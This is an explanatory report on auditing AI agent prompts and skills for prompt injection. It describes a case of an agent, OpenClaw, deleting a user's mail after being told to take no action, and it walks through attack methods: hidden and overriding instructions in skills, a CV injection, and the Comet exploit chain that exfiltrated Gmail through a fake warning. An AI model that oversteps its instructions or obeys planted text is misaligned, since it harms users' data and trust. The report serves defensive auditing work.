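# Security audits of AI agent prompts and skills: how prompt-injection findings are rated, ranked and fixed

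## What an agent audit examines and what counts as a finding

A security audit of an AI agent reviews everything that can steer the agent or give it capabilities: the developer's instructions, the installed add-on packages, the functions it can call and the outside text it reads. The auditor looks for ways hostile text could make the agent leak data or act against its user, and records each one as a finding. Much of the vocabulary comes from ordinary software security, where auditors have long listed flaws, rated them and tracked the repairs. That vocabulary only partly fits agents, because much of what steers an agent is plain prose, and a language model may act on a sentence wherever it appears.

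### The parts of an agent

An agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools, often over many steps. The model itself only produces text. A surrounding program sends it the task and a list of available tools, and the model outputs a request to call one. The program runs the call, adds the result to the text so far and sends the text back to the model, repeating this until the task is done. Apart from its training, the model's only information is this accumulated text, called the context window.

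In an invented example, an online shop runs a customer-support agent that reads customer mail, looks up orders, issues refunds and sends mail. The agent also uses a third-party reporting skill with a bundled script. Its system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives the model before any user speaks, might cover when a refund is due and how to address customers. Its tools are the functions it can call, such as an order lookup. Issuing a refund is a privileged action, meaning one that uses authority the customer does not have. An audit of this agent will turn up eight findings.

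Some of an agent's tools are part of its own program. Others come from an MCP server, a program that offers tools through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting models to outside data and functions. The server describes each tool in words, and the model uses these descriptions to choose a tool. Whoever writes a description can therefore influence the model before it calls the tool. Under the protocol's specification, developers should treat these descriptions as untrusted unless they trust the server, though its maintainers acknowledge that the protocol cannot enforce this.

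A skill is a folder that an agent loads when a task calls for it. It contains an instruction file named SKILL.md and often some scripts. According to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic introduced the format in October 2025 and released it as an open standard that December. Several dozen products now support it, including GitHub Copilot and OpenAI Codex. Part of the appeal is that writing a skill takes no programming. SKILL.md opens with a short header that gives the skill's name and description, and the rest is free-form instructions.

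Loading happens in stages, which Agent Skills' *Specification* defines as follows:

1. At startup the agent loads only the name and description of every installed skill, roughly 100 tokens each (a token is a word or a piece of one).
2. When a task matches a description, the agent reads the whole body of that SKILL.md, ideally under 5,000 tokens.
3. If the instructions point to further files, the agent opens reference documents or runs scripts as it needs them.

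Anthropic's documentation describes a skill for PDF files. When a user asks for a summary of a PDF, the agent reads the skill's main file but not its form-filling guide, because the task doesn't need it. When the instructions call for a script, the agent runs it, and only the output enters the context window, not the code.

Loading a skill in stages was meant to save space, but it also helps an auditor decide where to look. A skill's description is in the system prompt of every session, even when nobody uses the skill, and the model judges whether the skill is relevant from words the skill's author chose. When a script runs, however, the model may see only a line of output such as "Validation passed" and nothing of what else the script did. In the invented shop, the reporting script could copy the order table to a stranger's server while producing a good report, and the agent would see only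 the report. An auditor therefore has to read the script, because the agent can't reliably say whether its skills are safe.

The auditor also has to check which actions the running system permits, rather than rely on what a skill declares about itself. A skill's header has an optional field, marked as experimental in the specification, that lists tools the skill may use without further approval. Li and colleagues found that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, applies this field, while Anthropic's Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents, does not read it. The same skill can therefore have different permissions in two products from one company.

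An audit of a skill covers only the version examined. Users, however, typically approve a skill once, at installation, and Li and colleagues point out that this approval attaches to the skill's identity and carries over to whatever the author changes later.

The inventory also has to include the standing notes that many agents load at startup from files such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. A skill that can write to the disk can alter those notes and so change sessions in which it never runs. The inventory has to cover settings files too. OWASP's *Agentic Skills Top 10* (2026), a catalogue of risks from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, cites flaws in Claude Code through which opening a malicious code repository could run an attacker's code and leak access keys before the user saw any dialog.

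Searching only for malicious code would miss much of this. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path* reports on components that the security vendor Ox Security examined in 2026. Of the agent skills Ox flagged, 26% involved prompt injection or tool poisoning, and none ran code on installation or import. The sample includes only skills that Ox's own methods marked as suspicious, so it cannot give the rate among skills in general. It does suggest that auditors should read a skill's prose as closely as its scripts.

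### Prompt injection and the missing boundary

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. In the direct form, the attacker types the text into the system. IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?* describes how Kevin Liu, a Stanford student, told Microsoft's Bing Chat to ignore its previous instructions and asked what was written at the beginning of the document above. The chatbot disclosed its hidden instructions.

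In indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts instructions in content that the agent reads. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (UK National Cyber Security Centre, December 2025) describes a recruitment system that asks a model to score each CV against a set of requirements. One candidate hides a sentence in his CV telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve him for interview. He can do this without access to the system, just as an attacker in the invented shop needs only the support address. NIST, the US standards agency, calls indirect injection "agent hijacking" when it makes an agent take harmful actions.

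(Usage varies a little. Li and colleagues file hostile instructions that an author writes into a skill under "direct injection", although the user of that skill never typed them.)

Security engineers tend to compare prompt injection to SQL injection, an attack on databases that dates back to the 1990s. In SQL injection, a website takes a name from a form and pastes it into a database command. The attacker enters a fragment of a command instead of a name, and the database executes it. The two attacks look alike because in both, something that should have been data is treated as an instruction.

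David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, regards comparing prompt injection to SQL injection as dangerous because it implies that both can be fixed the same way. Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the user's input to the database separately, so the database never interprets the input as part of the command. A language model has no such separation. It receives the system prompt, the tool descriptions, the skill and the customer's email as one sequence of tokens, from which it predicts the next. Developers can mark the email as data or train the model to give the system prompt priority. These measures help, but the underlying technology still doesn't distinguish instructions from data, and David C thinks there is a good chance that prompt injection will never be fixed the way parameterised queries fixed SQL injection.

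That argument rests on how the models work and may not hold forever, but recent results fit it so far. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes small models that researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology had retrained to resist injection. Off-the-shelf attacks succeeded on average in less than 0.5% of attempts, but attackers who kept rewriting their text over about 250 tries succeeded on up to 10% of 40 tasks. The researchers had chosen those tasks because simple attacks already worked on them against an unprotected model, so the 10% figure comes from a stress test and is a poor guide to everyday use. Audits still have to plan for patient attackers.

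David C proposes instead treating the model as an easily confused deputy. In a classic "confused deputy" flaw, someone with low privileges gets a component with high privileges to use them on his behalf. Programmers can fix the classic flaw, but with a language model he would assume that the confusion will sometimes happen and ask how much harm it could do. His answer is as much as giving the attacker direct access to the agent's tools. He also cites a rule of thumb from an exchange between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model processing someone's text should have only that person's privileges.

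The rule is awkward for the invented shop, because handling refund requests that come by mail is a large part of the agent's job. A customer may ask about her own order, so the agent may look it up while reading her mail. But she may not grant herself a refund, so the agent may not grant one while reading her mail either. Something outside the model has to decide whether the refund is due, such as ordinary code that checks the order against the shop's returns policy.

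If no model can reliably separate instructions from data, then every agent is vulnerable to prompt injection, and a finding that reports only this is of no use to the owner. The auditor should identify text the agent reads that a stranger can write, and a harm that text can cause.

### Malicious, careless and exploitable skills

A skill may have a weakness because its author was malicious or careless, or because hostile text can misuse it even though its author was honest and competent.

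A malicious skill is designed to do harm, usually while appearing useful. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a December 2025 demonstration in which researchers at Cato CTRL built a "GIF Creator" that could silently download and run ransomware. The attack may also be in the skill's written instructions. OWASP describes skills whose "Prerequisites" section has instructions to paste in terminal commands that fetch "helper tools" from the attacker's site. A harmless skill can also become malicious later if someone takes over its author's account.

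A careless skill author might ask for access to the whole disk when the skill needs only one folder, or let a script install whatever version of a package is newest. Anyone who gains control of that package then gains a way into every agent that uses the skill.

The exploitable skill is the hardest of these to spot because its files may contain nothing wrong. Li and colleagues give a sample PDF skill that tells the agent to download PDFs from the network before processing them. The instruction is sensible, but it lets anyone who can supply a PDF to the agent put text into its context window. Anthropic warns in its documentation that even a trustworthy skill can become dangerous if the outside content it depends on changes.

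Auditors can distinguish carelessness from mere exploitability by asking whether the author could remove the weakness and keep the skill's function. An unpinned package is careless, since pinning the version takes almost no effort. If a skill's purpose is to read strangers' PDFs, the author can't remove its exposure to those files, so that weakness is merely exploitable.

The distinction matters because each kind of skill needs a different response. The owner can repair a careless skill. For an exploitable one, the owner has to limit what the agent may do while it handles outside text. A malicious skill has to be removed, and deleting its folder may not be enough, since OWASP describes skills that write backdoor instructions into the agent's identity file, where they remain after the skill is deleted. The owner then has to search that file too and replace any passwords or keys the skill could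 have read.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their scanner, SkillScan, cannot reliably separate malicious code from negligent code or from patterns that are merely dangerous, and they use "vulnerability" for all of these. Skills for security testing make the causes harder to tell apart because they legitimately do many of the things that malware does. If the invented shop's reporting script sends order numbers to its author's server, the same line of code could be stealing data or collecting usage statistics that the author forgot to mention. A careful auditor therefore records the behaviour as fact and the cause as a judgement, with separate evidence for each. The auditor can reasonably start by looking for differences between a skill's description and what its files do, especially as nothing in the skill format checks that the two match.

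### What a finding records

OWASP's catalogue gives each risk a severity, a description, real-world evidence, attack scenarios and mitigations. Each entry describes a type of risk. A finding describes one weakness in one system, so it also has to include where the weakness is and how an attacker's text would lead to harm. The table shows a complete finding for David C's recruitment system, with details invented for illustration.

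| Part | What it records | The CV with a hidden sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Location | The file, tool or setting where the weakness sits | The step that acts on the model's score without any further check |
| Source of the hostile text | Who can write it, and how it reaches the agent | Any candidate, through an uploaded CV |
| Path | The steps from the text to the harmful action | The sentence enters the prompt, the model gives a top score, the system books an interview |
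| Consequence | What the attacker gains or the victim loses | An unqualified candidate takes an interview place |
| Evidence | What lets another person check the claim | The test CV, the model's full output, and the number of runs tried and succeeded |
| Severity | A tier or score, and the rule that produced it | Depends on the rating scheme in use |
| Proposed fix | The change, and where to make it | A recruiter checks each CV before the system books anything |

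The source of an attack is easy to confuse with the location of the weakness. The hostile sentence comes in through the CV, but the weakness is that the system acts on the score unchecked. An auditor who records only the CV encourages the owner to filter CVs for phrases like "ignore previous instructions". David C advises against relying on such lists, because an attacker can rephrase the request in endless ways.

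A suspicion becomes a finding when the auditor can show the path an attack would take. In the invented shop, the fact that customer mail may contain instructions becomes a finding only once the auditor can show that such an instruction can reach the refund tool with nothing in between to stop it. If a check in ordinary code turns out to reliably block the instruction, the entry was a false positive, a reported finding that is not a real weakness.

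The evidence a finding needs depends on the claim. To show that a script posts a password file to an outside address, an auditor needs no test run, only the relevant lines of code and a record of the exact version, since the author may later change the file. Claims about what the model will do are less certain, because the same malicious email can succeed on one run and fail on the next. A single success proves that the attack is possible but is little evidence of how often it works, and a single failure does not rule the attack out. It helps to rate confidence separately from severity. An auditor may have complete proof of a trivial leak and only a plausible, untested path to a fraudulent refund, and an owner who sees one label for both harm and confidence cannot tell these cases apart.

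## How auditors collect findings

Auditors usually start with the checks that take the least effort and save the more demanding ones for whatever remains in doubt. They list the agent's components, trace how untrusted text could trigger a harmful action, and scan the files with automated rules. They then have a language model read the files for meaning, run the agent or skill in a sandbox to see what it does, and have a person decide which results are findings.

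| Step | Input | Output | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | The agent's configuration, files and accounts | A list of instructions, skills, tools, credentials and content sources | Something that steers the agent is missing from the list |
| Path tracing | The inventory | Routes from untrusted content to a privileged action or an outbound channel | The auditor trusts an internal source that strangers can write to |
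| Pattern rules | The text and code of each skill | Matches, with file and line | Harmless code matches and reworded attacks don't |
| Reading by a model | The matches and the files around them | A verdict with a confidence and a reason | The verdict changes between runs, or the model believes a false explanation |
| Sandbox run | The skill or agent, a task and fake credentials | A log of commands, file changes and network traffic | The harmful part never runs |
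| Human confirmation | All the evidence so far | Findings, false positives and open questions | Reviewers see only what the earlier steps passed on |

Few published audits include every step. A scanner for public skills, for instance, can't trace paths through an agent because the agent that will install the skill is unknown at the time of the scan.

### Inventory

For each credential, such as the key an agent uses to log in to a payment service, the auditor should record what it permits, which may be more than the agent needs. In the example shop, the refund tool might accept only orders from the last 30 days, while its payment key allows refunds on any order. An attacker who gets the key can bypass the tool's limit. The auditor also records who can write to each source of content.

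NVIDIA's *A Trust Pipeline for Agent Skills* lists questions that a reviewer should be able to answer before approving a skill. These include whether the skill's description matches what its executable files do, whether it declares its access to the network, the command line and the user's files, and whether it needs that access. If an answer is unclear, NVIDIA does not consider the skill ready for broad deployment.

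Files left out of the inventory are also left out of every later step. In NVIDIA's pipeline, the security scan skips a skill's artifact and evaluation directories, so a clean result doesn't apply to the files in them. NVIDIA's signature on its published skills covers every file. Users can use it to check that the files are the ones NVIDIA published, but not whether anyone inspected them all.

### Tracing paths to harm

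Each tool lets data move between trust zones, the parts of a system that deserve different levels of trust. *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026), an analysis by the security firm Trail of Bits, attributes many unwanted data paths to weak controls on these transfers or wrong assumptions about them.

The auditor can list the places where a stranger can write text, and also the agent's privileged actions and outbound channels, meaning any way for data to leave. Sending mail is an obvious channel. Fetching a web page is a less obvious one, because the agent can put private data into the address it requests, and whoever runs the site can then read it. For each pairing of a place with an action or channel, the auditor asks whether an instruction written there could lead the model to use that action or channel, and whether anything other than the model would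 stop it.

In the invented shop, customer mail can reach the refund tool. It can also reach the order lookup and then outgoing mail, so a stranger could ask for someone else's order and receive it in the reply. This second path doesn't require a flaw in any single tool, so a scanner that checks the tools one at a time could miss it.

Auditors can easily miss paths that run through stored data. Customers write the delivery notes in the shop's order database, even though the database looks like an internal source. An instruction left in a note reaches the model whenever the agent looks up that order, perhaps weeks later when a staff member asks for a report.

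### Pattern rules

A pattern rule flags every place where text or code matches a fixed description, such as any line that reads an environment variable (a setting a program inherits from the system, often an access key). Pattern rules are fast and give the same result every time.

SkillScan, the scanner that Liu and colleagues ran on 31,132 public skills, applies such rules to each SKILL.md and to scripts in Python, Shell and JavaScript. It looks for 14 patterns. In code, the rules match requests to outside addresses, for example, or commands that download a script and immediately run it. In prose, they match phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" and mentions of sensitive folders. The researchers kept the rules broad because a later stage can discard false alarms. The rules will raise many, since legitimate scripts also read their access keys from environment variables.

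Ordinary code scanners are no substitute for rules written for agents. In one of the paper's appendices, Liu and colleagues compare three of them, Bandit, Semgrep and Snyk Code, on 100 skills. The three caught between 58% and 68% of the vulnerable skills but none of the prompt injections. (Elsewhere in the paper the researchers say they made no such comparison, so the exact figures deserve some caution.)

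### Reading by a language model

Rules can't judge what an instruction means. For example, a skill might tell the agent to summarise the user's SSH keys, which give access to servers, in its next reply. That instruction contains no suspicious code, but it leaks the keys into the conversation. A language model can detect this problem, and it can also recognise that a skill for testing network security has a good reason to scan a network.

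SkillScan combines rules and models as follows:

1. The static rules and LLM-Guard, an open-source library of ready-made text checks, each examine the skills. LLM-Guard looks for injection attempts, passwords, invisible characters and text that resembles gibberish because someone has encoded it. A hit from either one makes the skill a candidate.
2. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a general-purpose language model, reads the whole of each candidate and returns a verdict, its evidence and a confidence between 0 and 1.
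3. If the model confirms a weakness with a confidence of at least 0.6, SkillScan flags the skill.
4. If the model contradicts a static rule, it needs a confidence of at least 0.8 to overturn the rule's finding.

The bar for overturning a finding is higher because the model may miss a subtle attack or accept a harmless-sounding explanation in the files. Liu and colleagues report that the higher bar reduced misses caused by the model by 23% on their validation set, though that can only be a few cases in a set of 200 skills.

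The static rules and LLM-Guard rarely picked out the same skills. Of 12,847 candidates, the rules alone picked out 90%, LLM-Guard alone picked out 9%, and both picked out only 128 skills. Liu and colleagues conclude that the two methods are complementary. But false alarms would also produce little overlap, and the model stage discarded more than a third of the candidates, leaving 8,126 flagged skills.

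Some of the discarded candidates were real problems. SkillScan gave 1,203 candidates a confidence between 0.4 and 0.6 and left them out of its count. When the researchers checked 50 of these by hand, they found 22 that were vulnerable and 19 that weren't, and the experts disagreed about the other nine. A survey can defensibly leave out uncertain cases, but an auditor of a single agent should pass them to a person for review.

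### How accurate SkillScan is

To test the pipeline, two security researchers labelled 200 skills by hand without seeing SkillScan's output, spending 15 to 30 minutes on each. They settled disagreements with a third researcher and classed 63 of the skills as vulnerable. In the table below, precision is the share of flagged skills that are vulnerable, and recall is the share of vulnerable skills that the scanner flags.

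| | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Static rules alone | 71.4% | 91.2% |
| Whole pipeline | 86.7% | 82.5% |

The whole pipeline found 52 of the 63 vulnerable skills and raised eight false alarms. The percentages imply that the static rules alone raised about 23 false alarms, so the model stage removed about 15 of them, but it also discarded five or six vulnerable skills that the rules had found. That is worthwhile in a survey of 31,132 skills, but probably not for the owner of one agent with a dozen skills, since a person working at the annotators' pace could read all twelve in three to six hours.

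The two researchers' initial labels agreed well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.83 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). But both worked from the same list of 14 patterns that SkillScan searches for, so the test measures how well the scanner applies that list and can't reveal kinds of weakness missing from it.

The model stage is also less repeatable than the rules. Its verdicts were 94.5% identical over three runs and 91.0% identical across three wordings of the prompt. Liu and colleagues say in their main text that the repeat runs covered every candidate, but in their appendix they report 11 changed verdicts among 200 skills, which gives the same 94.5% from a much smaller test. Of those 200 skills, 22 changed verdict in at least one of the two tests. An auditor can run the model several times and read by hand any skill whose verdict changes.

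Of the 11 skills the pipeline missed, five assembled a web address from fragments so that no rule matched it. Four disguised a harmful instruction as something innocent, such as backing up important files to secure cloud storage. The other two ran their harmful code only under certain conditions. Four of the eight false alarms were security tools performing their normal functions.

### SkillSpector's two passes

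NVIDIA's *SkillSpector*, a free scanner based on Liu and colleagues' study, separates rules from the model more sharply. Besides matching text, its static pass parses code into a tree and looks for calls that execute arbitrary commands. It also follows data from where it enters a script, such as an environment variable, to where it leaves, such as a network request. It compares files with signatures of known malware and looks up the skill's software packages in a public database of vulnerabilities.

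The optional model pass stays off until the user configures it, according to Help Net Security's *SkillSpector*. When it is on, a language model reads the flagged code in context, drops false alarms and explains the remaining findings. It also compares what a skill claims with what its code appears to do, which NVIDIA's *Scan Agent Skills Before Installation* recommends for finding misleading descriptions and vague triggers. Users who skip the model pass therefore get more false alarms and lose some checks.

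A malicious skill can include text meant to make the scanner's model rate it as safe. NVIDIA added protections against this to the scanner's prompt, but like other defences against prompt injection, they may fail. The scanner may also miss attacks in languages other than English. It can't read text in images or analyse compiled code, and it never runs the skill.

NVIDIA puts SkillSpector's precision with the model pass at about 87% but presents no test of its own. The figure matches SkillScan's 86.7% and may have been taken from it. SkillSpector now covers 68 patterns by NVIDIA's count, so there is little reason to assume the two scanners are equally precise.

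Adding a language model to a scanner can make it worse. Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Wears Markdown*, tested Cisco's Skill Scanner on 80 malicious and 60 benign skills. In its default configuration, without a language model, the scanner caught 91% of the malicious skills and wrongly flagged 33 benign ones. With Qwen3:8B, a small model, switched on, it caught 85% and wrongly flagged 40. A stronger model might have done better, but an owner can't assume that adding a model improves a scanner.

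### Running the agent in a sandbox

An auditor can run the skill in a sandbox, an isolated environment where a program can't reach anything valuable. The auditor plants fake credentials there, gives the agent an ordinary task that should trigger the skill, and records which commands run, which files change and where network traffic goes. This log is direct evidence of the agent's behaviour, which auditors can only predict when they apply rules to the skill or read it.

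*Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to public skills in a follow-up to the SkillScan study. Static checks had flagged 4,287 of 98,380 skills as suspicious. The researchers ran each flagged skill three to five times with varied inputs and a 60-second limit, watching for signs such as a fake key in traffic to an outside address. They found at least one such sign in 762 skills.

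Truong-Le and colleagues measured how much the log adds. They gave a language model different kinds of evidence about the same 140 skills and compared its F1 scores, which combine precision and recall into one number with a maximum of 1. The model scored 0.70 from the skills' content alone. Adding sandbox evidence raised the score to 0.85, and adding static findings as well raised it to 0.89. The attacks did not succeed in the sandbox, because the agent skipped any dangerous action it met and recorded the command and the reason.

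Truong-Le and colleagues count an agent's report that it refused to send credentials as evidence of dangerous intent only if they can trace the instruction to send them to the skill's own files. The report alone doesn't prove that the skill sent any credentials, or even requested them.

A clean sandbox run is weak evidence that a skill is safe. *MalSkillBench* (2026), a benchmark of malicious skills, checks each sample in a sandbox, and a sample can fail the check because the agent never invokes the skill or because a script stops at a syntax error. A skill that waits two minutes before acting would also look clean in a 60-second test. Truong-Le and colleagues add that the agent in the sandbox decides which permitted actions to try, so the evidence can differ from run to run.

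Liu and colleagues report testing 25 skills in a sandbox, all of which SkillScan had flagged with high severity and high confidence. Eighteen behaved as predicted, four gave unclear results and three were false alarms on security tools. This contradicts the paper's ethics statement, in which the researchers say they executed no potentially malicious skills.

### Human confirmation

In the follow-up study by Liu, Chen and colleagues, two of the researchers independently reviewed all 762 skills that had shown suspicious behaviour at run time. They read the logs, inspected the code and compared what each skill did with its documentation. The team confirmed 157 skills as malicious, about one in five. If they had relied on sandbox evidence alone, they would have misclassified many skills that the reviewers cleared, because contacting an undocumented domain was enough to send a skill to review,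 and many legitimate programs do that.

The need for review grows when malicious skills are rare. In the test by Truong-Le and colleagues, the full system caught 68 of the 80 malicious skills and wrongly flagged five of the 60 benign ones, with no human involved. But more than half of the test skills were malicious, compared with a confirmed rate of about one in 600 in the registries that Liu, Chen and colleagues studied. If the error rates stayed the same in those registries, the system would raise about 60 false alarms for every malicious skill it caught. This estimate is rough because it rests on only five false alarms, but it shows how a scanner can do well on a benchmark and still overwhelm a registry's reviewers.

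Human review can't make up for what earlier steps missed. In the follow-up study, 94,093 skills matched no pattern, and the researchers neither ran nor reviewed them. The two reviewers had also written the detection patterns, so a kind of attack they hadn't thought of could have escaped both the patterns and the review.

### A human audit of a browser agent

Some auditors begin with the whole product instead of its files. Perplexity hired Trail of Bits to test Comet, a web browser with a built-in AI assistant, before its launch. The firm describes the work, including an exploit it recorded in April 2025, in *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026).

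The auditors first divided the system into two trust zones. One was the user's machine, with its browser profiles, cookies and browsing data, and the other was Perplexity's servers, which hosted the chat and agent sessions. They then examined the assistant's tools, such as those for fetching pages, controlling the browser and searching its history, as paths between the two zones. From this, they identified where an attacker's text might extract private data from a user's logged-in session.

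Next they built working attacks against the assistant. In each one, a user asked for a summary of a web page that the attacker controlled, and the user's Gmail messages ended up on the attacker's server. In several, the page told the assistant to fetch more pages as part of a supposed summary or security check, and one of those pages redirected it to Gmail. Because the user was logged in there, the assistant could read the mail, and it then submitted the text to an address the attacker supplied.

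A scanner would have found little to match in Comet's files, because the hostile text was on someone else's website, and redirects and page fetches are a normal part of browsing. The weakness came from combining them, and the auditors found it by asking what the tools could do together.

The auditors also adapted their attacks to the assistant's responses. In one attack, a fake system warning contained accidental misspellings. When the auditors corrected them, the assistant recognised the warning as fraudulent and ignored it, so the attack worked only with the mistakes left in. Nobody would have written a rule for this effect, and it is a good reason to try several wordings before concluding that an agent resists an attack. The auditors also chained two pages, using a fake user message on the first to grant permissions that the instructions on the second relied on.

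Trail of Bits doesn't report how often each attack succeeded. Perplexity's security lead says the work helped the company close the gaps before launch, but Trail of Bits' account doesn't describe a retest.

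## The kinds of finding that audits produce

Most findings are simpler than the attacks on Comet. They fall into nine kinds, based on what is wrong with the agent and so what its owner has to change. Some weaknesses belong to two kinds. The invented shop's agent has eight findings, one of each kind except hidden instructions.

### Weaknesses in what the agent reads

The most basic kind is untrusted text mixed with instructions. The shop's program builds each prompt by placing the customer's email directly below the refund rules, so the agent can mistake a line in the email for another rule. An auditor can show this harmlessly with a test email that asks the agent to sign its reply "Captain". If the reply is signed that way, the agent has followed an instruction in the email. Clear markers around the email make this less likely but not impossible.

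A hidden instruction is placed where the model reads it but a person normally doesn't. It might be in a Markdown comment, which a browser doesn't display, or in zero-width characters. It can be harmless, such as one that tells a documentation skill to end every page with a particular word. Liu and colleagues describe a worse case, a code-review skill with 312 stars on GitHub. Its hidden comments told the agent to approve any code that carried the comment "security-exempt", and to send parts of the conversation to an outside address. To catch hidden instructions, auditors have to read the raw file instead of the formatted page. An overriding instruction tells the agent to disregard its user or developer, and it may be in plain view.

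Some skills fetch part of their instructions from the internet each time they run. The shop's reporting skill downloads its layout rules from its author's website. The rules currently call for totals in bold, but the author could change them at any time to call for the customer list. Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues, in *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills*, found the same design in a skill from the website Moltbook. That skill runs every few hours without supervision, checks a server for new instructions and overwrites its own files with them. Whoever runs the server can therefore redirect every agent that uses the skill, so an audit of the current files is weak evidence of how the skill will behave later.

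One behaviour can produce two findings. *clawhub* (2026), an audit published in the skills directory skills.sh, covers a skill that installs other skills from an open marketplace. It lists the third-party content the skill brings in as one finding and the web address that can influence the agent at run time as another.

### Secrets, permissions and actions

A secret in a prompt or skill can leak because the model may repeat anything in its context window. The shop's developer put the payment key in the system prompt. An auditor can test for a leak by replacing the key with a made-up one and asking the agent, as a customer, to quote its instructions. A skill can also leak secrets that aren't in its files. Snyk, a security company, describes popular, working skills that tell the agent to pass access keys, passwords and even credit card numbers through its context window and into logs as plain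 text.

Giving an agent more permission than its task needs does no harm by itself, but it increases what an attacker can do after exploiting another weakness. The shop's payment key is one example, since it works for any order. OWASP gives another, a weather skill that reads the file containing all of the agent's access keys. A simple check is to compare the agent's permissions with those it used over the past month. Any it didn't use may be safe to remove.

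An outbound channel is open when the agent can send data to any address. The shop's agent only has to answer the customer who wrote in, but its mail tool accepts any recipient. If an auditor can get it to send a greeting to a second mailbox, an attacker can probably get it to send an order history. OWASP advises against all-or-nothing network permissions and recommends a list of allowed domains. Data can still leak through a short list if it includes a site where anyone can open an account and receive what the agent posts.

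The next kind of finding is an irreversible action that an agent can take without approval. If an agent sends a reply instead of drafting it, no one has time to correct it. The shop's agent pays refunds on the model's decision alone. These findings matter even without an attacker. OWASP recounts how Summer Yue, a researcher at Meta AI, asked the open-source agent OpenClaw to review her inbox without taking any action, and it deleted large volumes of mail before someone stopped it.

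### Dependencies and logs

A dependency is a software package that a skill needs to run. It is unpinned if the skill accepts any version, or any version above some minimum. The shop's reporting script installs the newest release of a charting package, so the code that runs today may differ from the code the auditor read. To pin the package, the author names an exact version and adds a hash, which is a fingerprint of the package file that changes if anyone alters the file.

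Pinning a package's version only helps if that version is safe. OWASP cites a skill for summarising YouTube videos that imported a package called "yutube-dl-core", which installed a backdoor. A pinned copy would have installed the same backdoor every time, so the auditor has to check which package a skill names as well as which version.

Missing logs are an exception to the rule that a finding needs an attack path. Without a record of its agent's tool calls, the shop could not tell which refunds an attacker had obtained or which customers' data had left. To test for this, the auditor can ask the owner to show what the agent did on a given day. OWASP wants logs of file access, network calls, shell commands and changes to the agent's memory. The logs also need protection because they can accumulate secrets.

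These are the invented shop's eight findings:

| No. | Finding | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Customer mail follows the refund rules in the prompt with nothing to separate them | Untrusted text mixed with instructions |
| 2 | The reporting skill downloads its layout rules on every run | Instructions fetched at run time |
| 3 | The system prompt contains the payment key | Secret in a prompt |
| 4 | The payment key allows refunds on any order | More permission than the task needs |
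| 5 | The mail tool sends to any address | Open outbound channel |
| 6 | The agent pays refunds with no outside check or approval | Irreversible action without approval |
| 7 | The reporting script installs the newest charting package | Unpinned dependency |
| 8 | The agent keeps no record of its tool calls | Missing logs |

Some of these are worse together than apart, which affects the order of repair.

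### SkillScan's 14 patterns

Liu and colleagues classify weaknesses in more detail but cover only skills. They took their four categories from existing security catalogues before examining any skills, then derived their 14 patterns from a first batch of 500 skills. The counts below come from a later sample of 1,218 skills, and a skill can match several patterns.

| Category | Pattern | What it covers | Skills |
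|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Instruction override | Commands to ignore the user or the system | 23 |
| | Hidden instructions | Directives in comments or markup | 31 |
| | Exfiltration commands | Instructions to send context elsewhere | 18 |
| | Behaviour manipulation | Subtle steering of the agent's decisions | 26 |
| Data exfiltration | External transmission | Code that sends data to a fixed outside address | 89 |
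| | Environment variable harvesting | Code that collects keys from system settings | 127 |
| | File system enumeration | Searches for sensitive files | 68 |
| | Context leakage | Code that sends out the conversation | 28 |
| Privilege escalation | Excessive permissions | Access beyond the stated purpose | 94 |
| | Sudo or root execution | Administrator rights without a clear reason | 41 |
| | Credential access | Code that reads tokens, keys or password stores | 52 |
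| Supply chain | Unpinned dependencies | Packages with no fixed version | 156 |
| | External script fetching | Code that the skill downloads and runs | 67 |
| | Obfuscated code | Code that conceals what it does | 55 |

The list has no pattern for missing logs or for irreversible actions without approval, since those depend on the agent that installs the skill.

The counts are also a poor guide to how common each pattern is among skills in general, because Liu and colleagues added extra examples of rare weaknesses to the sample to have enough cases to study. As a result, 38.7% of the sampled skills had at least one weakness, compared with 26.1% of all 31,132 skills. The distortion is largest for prompt injection. Its four patterns have 98 matches among the 1,218 sampled skills, while SkillScan flagged only 209 skills for prompt injection in the whole collection.

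### How common the weaknesses are

Rates for public skills have to come from the full collection:

| Category | Skills flagged | Share of 31,132 |
|---|---|---|
| Data exfiltration | 4,133 | 13.3% |
| Privilege escalation | 3,671 | 11.8% |
| Supply chain | 2,296 | 7.4% |
| Prompt injection | 209 | 0.7% |
| Any weakness | 8,126 | 26.1% |

The categories add up to more than the total because 44% of the flagged skills had weaknesses in at least two of them. Liu and colleagues estimate that the true overall rate is between 23% and 30%, after allowing for errors and for the model's changing verdicts. They suspect that prompt injection is rare and hard to detect, so 0.7% may be too low.

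"Data exfiltration" sounds worse than what many of these skills do. A match means a skill contains something that looks like a way to collect or send data, and nobody checked whether most of the flagged skills ever sent any. For example, SkillScan flagged 67.4% of the security-testing skills in the smaller sample, but when the researchers reviewed 60 flagged security skills by hand, they judged about two thirds to be behaving as legitimate tools.

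The severity figures also need careful reading. Of all the skills, 5.2% had at least one high-severity pattern, and another 12.8% had only low-severity patterns, such as unpinned packages. Liu and colleagues say the high-severity patterns strongly suggest malicious intent, but when they reviewed the 87 skills they considered most dangerous, they found clear signs of malice in only 23. The 5.2% is therefore better read as the share of skills that someone should examine soon than as the share that are malicious.

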